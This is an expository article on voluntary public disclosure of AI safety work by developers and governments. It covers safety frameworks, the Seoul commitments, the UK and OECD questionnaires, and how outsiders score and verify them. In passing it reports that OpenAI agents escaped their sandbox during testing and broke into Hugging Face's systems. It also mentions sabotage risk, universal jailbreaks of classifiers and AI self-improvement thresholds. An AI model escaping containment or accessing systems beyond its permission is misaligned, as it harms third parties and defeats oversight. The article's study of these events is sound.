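# Voluntary public disclosure of AI safety work by governments and developers

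## What gets disclosed, to whom, and what makes it voluntary

Voluntary disclosure of AI safety work means that companies that train the most capable AI models, and governments that test those models, publish what they know about the dangers without being legally required to. These companies, usually called "developers", include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, at or near the highest level of ability of its time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the safety plans of twelve developers. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the severe dangers that the plans most commonly cover: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that takes over the work of AI research.

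Developers hold most of the evidence about the dangers of AI. They choose the tests, keep the logs, and use new models before anyone else does. Legislators, ordinary users, and other outsiders who want to judge the risk depend on what developers decide to disclose. California and the European Union now require some of this disclosure by law, but most of the practice developed without those laws.

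### Plans, results and events

A safety framework sets out how a developer will look for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. For example, in the version of its Preparedness Framework that METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capability in biology until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It defines "High" as meaningful help to a novice, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks it compared. All twelve describe measures against misuse of a released model, but only eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

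Anyone with the text can check what a plan covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores frameworks against weighted criteria, and it gave Google DeepMind's framework 50% for sharing evaluation results. In that framework, the company says it aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. However, it keeps discretion over what to tell them and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports when it releases a model. Such scores measure only what a company promises. The records that would show whether it keeps those promises, such as board minutes and the notes behind a release decision, are kept inside the company.

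A safety evaluation tests a model for abilities or tendencies that could cause serious harm. METR ran one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, illustrate what such evaluations involve. Some were uplift trials, which measured how much novices gained from having access to the model. In others, the model itself attempted parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

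Developers publish results like these alongside the model in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos model are of this type. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark scores and a significant leap in cyber capabilities before it released the model.

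Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from reading the results in evaluations and model reports. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out, and the published number looks the same either way. To tell the difference, someone has to run the test again or at least go through the original transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that transcripts can show that a test used weak attacks or missed part of the system. METR did something close to this for Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model works against its own developer. Anthropic gave METR existing internal material and answered its questions in writing and in conversation.

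An incident report describes an event in which a model caused or nearly caused harm. The best-known case of 2026 involved AI agents at OpenAI, which are models that act on their own through software tools. During internal testing, the agents escaped their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior on site at OpenAI in July and August and published a report.

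Nobody can rerun an incident, so checking a report of one depends on logs and on the people who were there, and the developer controls access to both. Charnock and colleagues recount that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and their planned two days on site became six. Outsiders also need to know that an incident happened before they can check it. They can see when a company has not published a framework, but they may see no sign of an incident it keeps to itself.

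### Three audiences

A developer can take the same finding to the public, to a government in confidence, or to an outside tester that it has selected.

The clearest reason to limit disclosure comes from biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, warns that reporting how AI could assist a biological attack may draw attention to the possibility and so increase the risk being studied. The forum proposes three tiers of reporting, with some information released to the public and some only to narrower audiences.

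Commercial secrecy is the other reason, and it is easier to dispute. Charnock and colleagues examine it for the models that developers use in-house to do AI research. One figure they would like to see is the share of a company's computing power for running models that goes to this in-house use. A rise would be a sign that the company may be automating its research. Disclosing it might also alert a competitor to a new training run long before release, or prompt rivals to speed up their own automation. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public a rough summary and sending exact figures to regulators, or to third parties under a non-disclosure agreement. Other facts, such as which family a model belongs to, could go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay. This addresses the concern about competitors, but it doesn't help a developer whose real worry is that the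 regulator will dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues concede this, and add that developers are better off finding such problems early.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 accepted a similar division between public and restricted disclosure. They agreed to be open by default, with exceptions for risk and sensitive commercial information, and to reserve fuller detail for "trusted actors" such as their home governments (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also says that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right recipient.

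Confidential disclosure to governments has had some practical success. Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies that test frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to non-public versions of their classifiers. These are programs that screen a model's traffic for dangerous content. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Confidentiality made sense here because publishing a working jailbreak before the repair would have helped attackers. But the public knows of this work largely because the two companies chose to write about it afterwards.

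An outside tester such as METR sees confidential material and may also publish, on terms that it negotiates with the developer. Much turns on those terms. In their paper on embedded assessments, where testers get roughly the access of an employee, Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication:

- nothing at all
- a bare statement that a review took place
- a summary of the findings
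- a detailed report with the evidence behind them

A bare statement that a review took place may lead readers to assume the result was good. A summary gives them the conclusions but little means of judging the evidence. A detailed report lets them judge it, but takes longer to prepare and clear and might expose weaknesses that an attacker could use, so developers may be less willing to volunteer for it. The paper nonetheless recommends detailed reports at least once a quarter. Developers would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information before publication, which would not extend to findings that are merely unfavorable.

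One concession under discussion is an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the review had happened. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also let them hide a bad result. Readers would therefore seem to have little reason to put much weight on a good result from a developer with such a clause.

Actual agreements have been looser than the recommendation. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI kept the right to redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where it says otherwise. But some supporting context was removed without each removal being marked.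 Readers have to trust the tester's judgment about what mattered, so the tester's independence is important. An independent tester has full control over its own text, openly declares conflicts of interest, and receives no payment that depends on the outcome.

### From own initiative to legal duty

"Voluntary" covers very different amounts of pressure. In rising order:

1. *Own initiative.* The developer decides what to publish and when. Safety frameworks began this way: METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September.
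2. *Answer to a request.* Somebody else sets the questions, and the developer may decline. The UK government asked leading developers for their safety policies in 2023. METR sent a questionnaire on internal AI use to four companies for its pilot assessment in early 2026, and all four answered.
3. *Public pledge.* The developer promises future disclosure in front of witnesses, usually a government. The commitments that the Biden administration secured from companies, beginning in 2023, belong here.
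4. *Pledge with a deadline or a common format.* At Seoul sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The G7 group of large economies runs a reporting scheme in which developers answer a shared set of questions.
5. *Legal duty.* California's Senate Bill 53 obliges a large developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it.

The safety framework went from a company's own idea to a statutory requirement in little more than two years. The biggest change along the way was that outsiders could more easily identify a failure. A company that acts on its own initiative can be held only to its own earlier statements. Once it makes a pledge, outsiders can hold it to the text, though vague wording leaves room for argument. A deadline removes much of that room, because once it passes anyone can check whether the document has been published.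 A law adds an authority with the power to enforce the requirement.

Some cases move from one step to another or are hard to place. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Nobody had required this, but his public statement turned an initiative into a pledge, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed with a similar one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is hard to place because companies choose whether to sign it, yet Charnock and colleagues group it with the laws of California and New York as regulation that requires private reports.

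A developer that is legally required to report may still decide most of what the report contains. Senate Bill 53 requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the EU code calls for a description of how a model has been used to develop other models. Neither specifies what information about those internal models developers must disclose or make public.

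If a developer also chooses when reviews happen, it may be more likely to invite one when it expects a favorable result. This is a reason to be careful with any run of good results from voluntary reviews.

### The summits, and four questions for each case

Several pledges came out of a series of international AI summits, which gave governments an opportunity to request them and set a deadline for companies.

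- November 2023: Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- 21–22 May 2024: Seoul, with South Korea and the United Kingdom as joint hosts
- February 2025: Paris, France
- February 2026: New Delhi, India
- 21–22 June 2027: Geneva, Switzerland

The fifth summit will be in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The announcement gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets no publication deadline for companies, whereas the Seoul summit set one tied to the Paris summit.

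Questionnaires, summit pledges and statutes can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: what the developer or government was asked to disclose, what it published, who could check it, and what happened to those that did not comply.

At Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. The pledge concerned access to models, so it did not itself disclose anything to the public. The companies and the UK institute could know whether access had been given, but everyone else had to rely on the press. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide access. Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble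 over access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

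## Questionnaires answered in public, from the UK request of 2023 to the G7 scheme

In the autumn of 2023 the UK government wanted AI developers to give it access to models before release and to publish their safety policies. The second was easier to do. In September Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, asked leading companies to publish their policies before the Bletchley Park summit opened on 1 November.

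### The UK request

Donelan's request covered nine areas. Officials described each of them in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for people reading the companies' answers:

1. responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what to do as models become more dangerous
2. model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
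3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities that outsiders find
6. identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks
7. research on the risks of AI
8. prevention and monitoring of misuse
9. controls and audits of training data

Many of the companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to work on six of the nine areas, and the UK added capability scaling, misuse and training data. These companies could therefore answer much of the questionnaire by citing their earlier pledges, as Meta did under at least four headings.

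In the same week, on 26 October, the government published a discussion paper that described rapid progress in frontier AI and warned that models might come to exceed human understanding, and even human control. The guide followed a day later, together with the companies' answers. It combined practices that some developers already followed with others that academics and civil society groups were still considering. Officials called it a "potential menu" and wrote that it should not be read as mandatory policy.

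The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. It doesn't list Inflection AI, a start-up that was building a personal AI assistant. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)* (2023) covers all nine areas and is dated 30 October in the AGORA archive, two days before the summit. The UK Government now links to all seven policies on one page. It isn't clear whether ministers approached Inflection later than the others or Inflection took longer to write its policy.

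All seven companies that the government asked replied. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Mistral AI and xAI both sent leaders to the summit session that discussed state-led testing, but the government had not asked either company.

### A specific answer and a vague one

Responsible capability scaling was the newest of the nine areas, and answers about it differed widely. In the guide, the UK Government suggested that a company name its risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It also suggested making the thresholds testable enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one.

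Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* follows this pattern fairly closely. The company had published a Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and its answer to the UK summarized the policy's "AI Safety Levels". The lowest level is for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Models at level 2 show early signs of dangerous ability, for example by giving instructions for a biological weapon that are too unreliable to help or no better than what a search engine finds. Anthropic placed Claude at this level. A model reaches level 3 when it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or shows low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level.

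Readers of that answer can ask which level Anthropic's next model has reached and whether the safeguards for that level are in place. But the company still had a lot of room for judgment, because it did not say how much more useful than a textbook a model must be before the increase in risk is substantial, and it had not yet defined level 4. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's policy with the government's guidance. One of its main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

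Under the same heading, Meta (2023) wrote about its past, including a decade of work by its research team, its recent Llama models, its signature on the White House pledge and its "five pillars of responsible AI". On the more dangerous models that the question was about, it said that responsible AI work is iterative and that it looked forward to the discussions at the summit. In this passage, Meta named no level of danger and no condition under which it would pause, and it did not commit to act differently if a future model turned out to be dangerous.

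Meta was specific about work it had finished. Its answer on red teaming listed the kinds of harm and attack it had tested Llama 2 against, and mentioned an event in Las Vegas where more than 2,500 hackers had attacked its model and those of other companies. It said less about monitoring misuse after release, where its whole answer was "See response above."

The other companies fell between these two. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still preparing its approach for future models, and Microsoft referred readers to a policy that OpenAI had not finished. Inflection promised a "disciplined, phased approach" and said that it would not launch a model that failed its internal evaluations, but it set out no levels. OpenAI described a policy it was still developing and the risks it planned to track. It published that policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *An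 Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). By METR's count, all six companies in the original announcement had a published framework by December 2025, though a promise made at Seoul came in between. The questionnaire may have sped up some of this work, but OpenAI, at least, had begun before it answered.

### Scoring the answers

The government published the answers without grading them. A group of 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, graded them within days, before the summit opened. They divided the government's guide into 42 practices and compared each company's text with each practice. A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked every score. The group did not score Inflection.

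| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data: it seems to have thought the question was about user data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling: no policy published yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling: referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling: no policy published yet |
| Amazon | 58% | Model reporting: no mention of model cards, no commitment to outside audits |
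| Meta | 48% | Protection of model weights, and monitoring of misuse |

Small differences in this table mean little. One point out of 84 separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The "maybe" category also affects the scale, because a company rated "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta.

A larger problem is that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues judged the companies against a guide that the companies may not have seen. The guide came out on the same day as the answers, and Anthropic had already sent its replies to the government in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The government had also said that it was not recommending any particular combination of practices. The researchers nevertheless treated the guide as "best practice" and concluded that no company was meeting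 it. They measured how much of the guide each company's text happened to cover, which is useful for finding gaps but is weaker evidence that a company had refused to do something.

The gaps that all six companies shared are probably the most informative part of the review. None of the companies invited outsiders to examine its training data or met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, including by quickly withdrawing a model. But all six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which led the reviewers to suspect that the government had worded it too loosely.

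In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival, called most of the government's requests fine but said that independent risk assessments were glaringly absent. He cared about how companies actually behaved and what resulted, not their written answers about policies or the skill of a red team. Any company, in his view, could claim to be careful enough. He wanted governments to set up panels of independent actuaries, the people who price risk for insurers, to estimate how much danger each developer was creating.

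Soares would have given all six companies an F. He ranked them anyway, as did his colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely. Both placed Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Amazon and Meta at the bottom. Ó hÉigeartaigh's group also scored Amazon and Meta lowest, but put OpenAI only fourth. This may be because Soares and Gray judged whether the policies were good, while the larger group judged whether they matched the guide. Soares first placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind, but reversed the order after Gray pointed out that DeepMind had discussed biological weapons, whereas Microsoft never mentioned catastrophic risks.

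Gray also doubted that the answers contained enough to evaluate. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of faults in its systems and another offered up to $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a serious assessment would have to look at companies' track records.

Some of this criticism has a good answer. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the publication as "an excellent development" because people could now see which companies were being more responsible and press for better policies or government action. Soares himself thought asking for the policies was a fine step, but not the one governments should put first. Outsiders can also compare a company's later conduct with its written policy.

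*How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* soon made that comparison in one of the nine areas. It scored sixteen companies and laboratories out of 20 on how they accepted reports of faults in February 2024, after an outsider looked up their procedures and sent them test reports. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 18, Inflection 16, Meta 14, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12 and Amazon 6. Listing an email address and replying to messages would have been enough to earn 17 points and a place in the top five.

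Meta came out slightly ahead of Anthropic here, although its written answers had been the weakest and Anthropic's the strongest. This is limited evidence, since the test covered one area and the earlier scores covered nine, but it does support Soares's point that a written policy is a poor guide to practice. It also suggests that his actuaries are not always necessary, because anyone can email a company and see whether it replies. Outsiders can't check most of the other areas so easily. OpenAI, for instance, told the UK that it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That promise is unusually precise, but only someone with access to OpenAI's records could confirm that it was kept.

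### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 tried a more permanent arrangement through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started while it held the group's presidency in 2023. The central product was a voluntary International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems. According to Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the code requires companies to test models before and after launch, give people a way to report harms and vulnerabilities, protect powerful systems from leaks and theft, and disclose their policies on governance and risk management.

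At first, outsiders had no common way to see who was following the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, to find a way to monitor this (UK Government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organizations in 10 countries and launched it on 7 February 2025. The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April and yearly updates after that.

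The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links its questions to numbered actions in the code. In the opening part, on identifying and evaluating risks, a company has to explain how it defines and classifies risks, how it looks for them, and how it tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. Other questions cover measurements and their caveats, outside experts, technical standards and work with other organizations. One yes-or-no question covers whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks.

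In the next part, on risk management and information security, a company describes what it does about the risks it finds, whether it tests in secure environments, and how it handles biased data, copyright and privacy. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the scheme, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, also lists incident reporting and information sharing. The questionnaire is therefore much broader than the UK's, which concentrated on frontier models, and extreme dangers are only one of its many subjects.

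### Who reported in 2025, and what they wrote

Thirteen companies had promised to take part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD announced the first 19 reports in April 2025 in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Twelve of the thirteen published within a few days of the deadline. Amazon's report appeared on 31 October, more than six months later.

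By the end of the year the OECD had published 25 reports. Nine came from Japan, where the process had begun. The participants included AI developers, telecommunications companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not take part, and neither did any Chinese company. The scheme may not have been open to Chinese companies, since Observatorio Global UDLAP describes eligible organizations as coming from OECD and related countries.

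OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a good example of the answers to these questions. OpenAI answered the first question, on defining risks, by summarizing its already published Preparedness Framework, including a "Critical" level at which a model needs safeguards before OpenAI develops it further. It then listed eight more kinds of risk, from privacy to misuse by business partners, and said that it measures them against defined thresholds, but did not give the thresholds.

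Some of OpenAI's answers are specific. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who spoke 45 languages between them. It also named two outside groups, METR and Apollo, that had tested its o1 model, and linked to the system card with their findings. Other answers are less detailed. OpenAI used nearly the same sentences to explain how it finds risks and how it reduces bias in its data. When the OECD asked whether it used incident reports, it answered only "yes".

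In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic begins its answer to the first question with "Please see". Referring readers elsewhere is sensible if a company has already published a long policy on the subject, but it means that such a report is often an index to earlier disclosures and contains little new to a specialist. The benefit of reporting is probably greater for companies that had published less before.

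The OECD analyzed the first round in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025. OECD (2025) said in announcing the results that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. It also said many organizations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain a model's behavior.

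The evidence for this is what the companies wrote about themselves. The OECD states that it does not review, screen, verify or redact reports before it publishes them. The companies also chose whether to take part. The analysis is therefore a reasonable guide to what participating companies consider good practice, but it can't establish how well they carry it out or what other companies do.

### The second version in 2026

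The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 technology ministers. Organizations now state whether they develop models, build applications or use other people's systems, and concentrate on the questions that apply to that role (OECD, 2026). The new version also takes account of AI agents and lets companies refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. The main aim was to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms, for whom the OECD wanted a simpler form.

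The biggest difference for readers is the format of the answers, which relied heavily on prose in the first version. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, companies select one prepared option or all that apply, depending on the question, and can name the tools and metrics they use.

More organizations took part in 2026. The OECD published 35 reports by late November, ten more than in all of 2025. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had sent none in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. As with Japan in the first round, a host government seems able to persuade its own companies to join. The newcomers include RATP, the Paris transport operator, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers.

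The increase added little to what is known about frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them. Amazon had not reported again by late November. About 16 of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 did so again, a modest share for a scheme built on annual updates. The OECD will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

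### Comparing and checking the answers

A common format makes reports easier to compare. The UK gave companies nine headings and left the rest to them. Amazon wrote little, Anthropic spread its replies over several web pages, and comparing the results took 15 people and a spreadsheet. In the OECD scheme, the questions come in a fixed order, and each report appears on a public website with its publication date and reporting period.

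The dates are useful because companies can change what is on their own sites. In his post before the summit, Soares quoted a sentence in which OpenAI explained why it called its policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In the archived copy of OpenAI's answer (OpenAI, 2023), the same sentence has "Preparedness Framework" instead. OpenAI appears to have updated its answer after it chose a new name. This change was harmless, but a company could revise a promise in the same way, and a reader without an old copy would have trouble noticing.

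Answers to the same question are not always comparable. Two companies' essays on how they classify risk, for example, may share no categories. Yes-or-no answers are easier to compare, but they may not distinguish between developers, since almost any serious developer can say that it uses incident reports. The multiple-choice form of 2026 has the same trade-off. Readers can count how many developers claim a practice but learn little about how thoroughly each one follows it. The switch to multiple choice also makes it harder to compare a company's 2026 report with its 2025 report, and such comparisons were one of the main attractions of an annual scheme.

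Neither the UK nor the OECD set up a way to check the answers. The OECD lists participants under a Hiroshima process "brand" but says the listing neither endorses a company nor certifies that it follows the code. It also tells companies to leave out anything confidential, so a government learns no more from a report than the public does. Outsiders can verify an answer mainly where it points to something beyond the company's own description, such as a test by METR or an address for reporting faults. A questionnaire could ask for more facts of this kind. The UK guide's standard for thresholds is that different observers with the same information would reach the same verdict. Using that standard to choose the questions would be demanding but sensible.

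The UK scheme also put more pressure on companies to answer than the OECD's does. The UK approached seven companies by name shortly before an international summit, so a refusal would have been obvious from the government's list. Even Meta, which had the least to say, responded. The OECD invites organizations of every kind, and nobody expects most of them to respond. Meta and xAI could decline to take part in both years without breaking a promise or drawing much attention.

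The OECD restored some of that pressure in May 2026 by publishing the names of more than 50 organizations that had pledged to use the new form. Readers could check the pledges against the reports as they came in. By late November only about 20 had reported, and Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. The OECD had set no final deadline, though, and accepts reports at any time.

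## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that followed

Meta and xAI did not join the OECD's scheme, but both had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They and fourteen other companies made the commitments on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The UK government called the agreement a world first, with signatories from the United States, China and the Middle East.

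### What the companies promised

AGORA reproduces the commitments in full. After an introduction come eight numbered paragraphs, in which each company promised to:

- I. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release
- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come
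- III. explain how it will choose safeguards that keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights
- IV. set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or release the model at all
- V. keep investing in its ability to do all this
- VI. assign responsibility and enough resources for the work
- VII. tell the public how it is carrying out the first six paragraphs, with some exceptions
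- VIII. explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its models, its framework and whether it follows the framework

Paragraphs II and IV, the core of the agreement, require a company to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and to stop developing or deploying a model if it can't bring the risk below that level. The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

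Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate". Ministers at Seoul hoped to narrow the differences. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds before the French summit.

The companies still define severe harm very differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes several of their definitions. xAI is concerned with attacks that cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind wrote of "severe harm" without defining it.

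Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgment itself. The exception covers details of how the company carries out the first six paragraphs. The duty to publish a framework is in the introduction, which has no exception for secrecy. A company could therefore use paragraph VII to justify leaving out the questions in a bioweapons test, but it would have trouble using it to justify publishing no framework.

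### Who published

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) counted four companies with frameworks. Thirteen of the sixteen signatories still had to write one.

Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax later joined the commitments. The UK government added names to its official list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a list of the companies that have published safety frameworks. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR listed seven signatories that had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other 11 of the 20 signatories had published the kind of framework they had promised, though xAI's was still a draft. Nvidia published its framework later that year, which brought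 the count to 12 by December.

The six signatories without a published safety framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI. They include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the only signatory from France, which hosted the summit set as the deadline for publishing.

Among the original sixteen companies, the number with a framework rose from three in September 2024 to ten in March 2025. The deadline was probably a major reason, since seven companies that had not written a framework before Seoul wrote one within ten months, when no law yet required it. The deadline had much less effect on the companies that missed it, as only one more published a framework in the rest of 2025.

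METR checks whether a safety framework exists. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed what the frameworks contained and was more critical, finding that most of the sixteen signatories had not met every part of the Seoul commitments. Its examples included Meta and xAI as well as Mistral.

Little seems to have changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a set of grades, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence up to 3 June. According to the index, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. There is no sign that any of the other four has published one, so METR's count of 12 out of 20 probably stands.

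Mistral failed the index overall. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it replied that the index penalizes open models. It said its customers can download its models, decide how to deploy them and add their own safety controls, whereas other companies decide privately what is safe. This is a fair point about who should control a model after release, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, because Mistral could still state which dangers would stop it from releasing a model. Meta also released models for anyone to download, and it published a framework.

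Mistral may have written a safety framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies supply one to the EU's AI Office.

The commitments contained no penalty, and neither host government appears to have publicly challenged the companies that missed the deadline. The main consequence for those companies was appearing on lists kept by METR and others. When the UK government announced the agreement, it highlighted signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates, naming Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, neither of which has published a framework.

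### The Chinese industry commitments

Some of China's leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. Chinese companies made a parallel set of promises in December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments. The Future of Life Institute, using a version from July 2025, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as signatories. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments.

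In the first commitment, companies promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which resemble the thresholds in paragraph II of the Seoul text. In the fourth, they promise regular penetration tests, in which testers attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. These tests concern the security of the infrastructure, while most Western frameworks are about what a model could help someone do.

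The index found no published framework from any of the three companies. Outsiders can therefore read the shared promise but cannot tell how any of the three interprets it, such as where DeepSeek sets its baseline.

The index's reviewers graded safety frameworks separately from the other subjects. Z.ai and Alibaba had not published one but each received a D-minus, which the institute attributed largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI has a framework but received a D. The institute found no procedure in it that connects a breached threshold to a release decision.

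### One framework taken apart

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of the more detailed safety frameworks. The second version, from April 2025, was still current in June 2026. It has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and tracks several kinds of risk, including AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the development of its successors.

OpenAI treats self-improvement as Critical when a model enables a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace can be sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. If a step of that size took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be two months.

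OpenAI's threshold is unusually precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and many wrote only of "meaningful uplift" or something similar. Even so, an outsider would find OpenAI's threshold hard to apply, because the company decides what counts as a generation and the progress happens internally before anything reaches the public.

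OpenAI describes several methods for drawing out everything a model can do, and received 90% for this part. But the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between the thresholds and particular tests or scores, so a reader can't tell in advance which result would put a model over a threshold. When OpenAI announces that a model is below the High threshold, the reader can check that it ran tests, but not whether another company would have reached the same conclusion from the same results.

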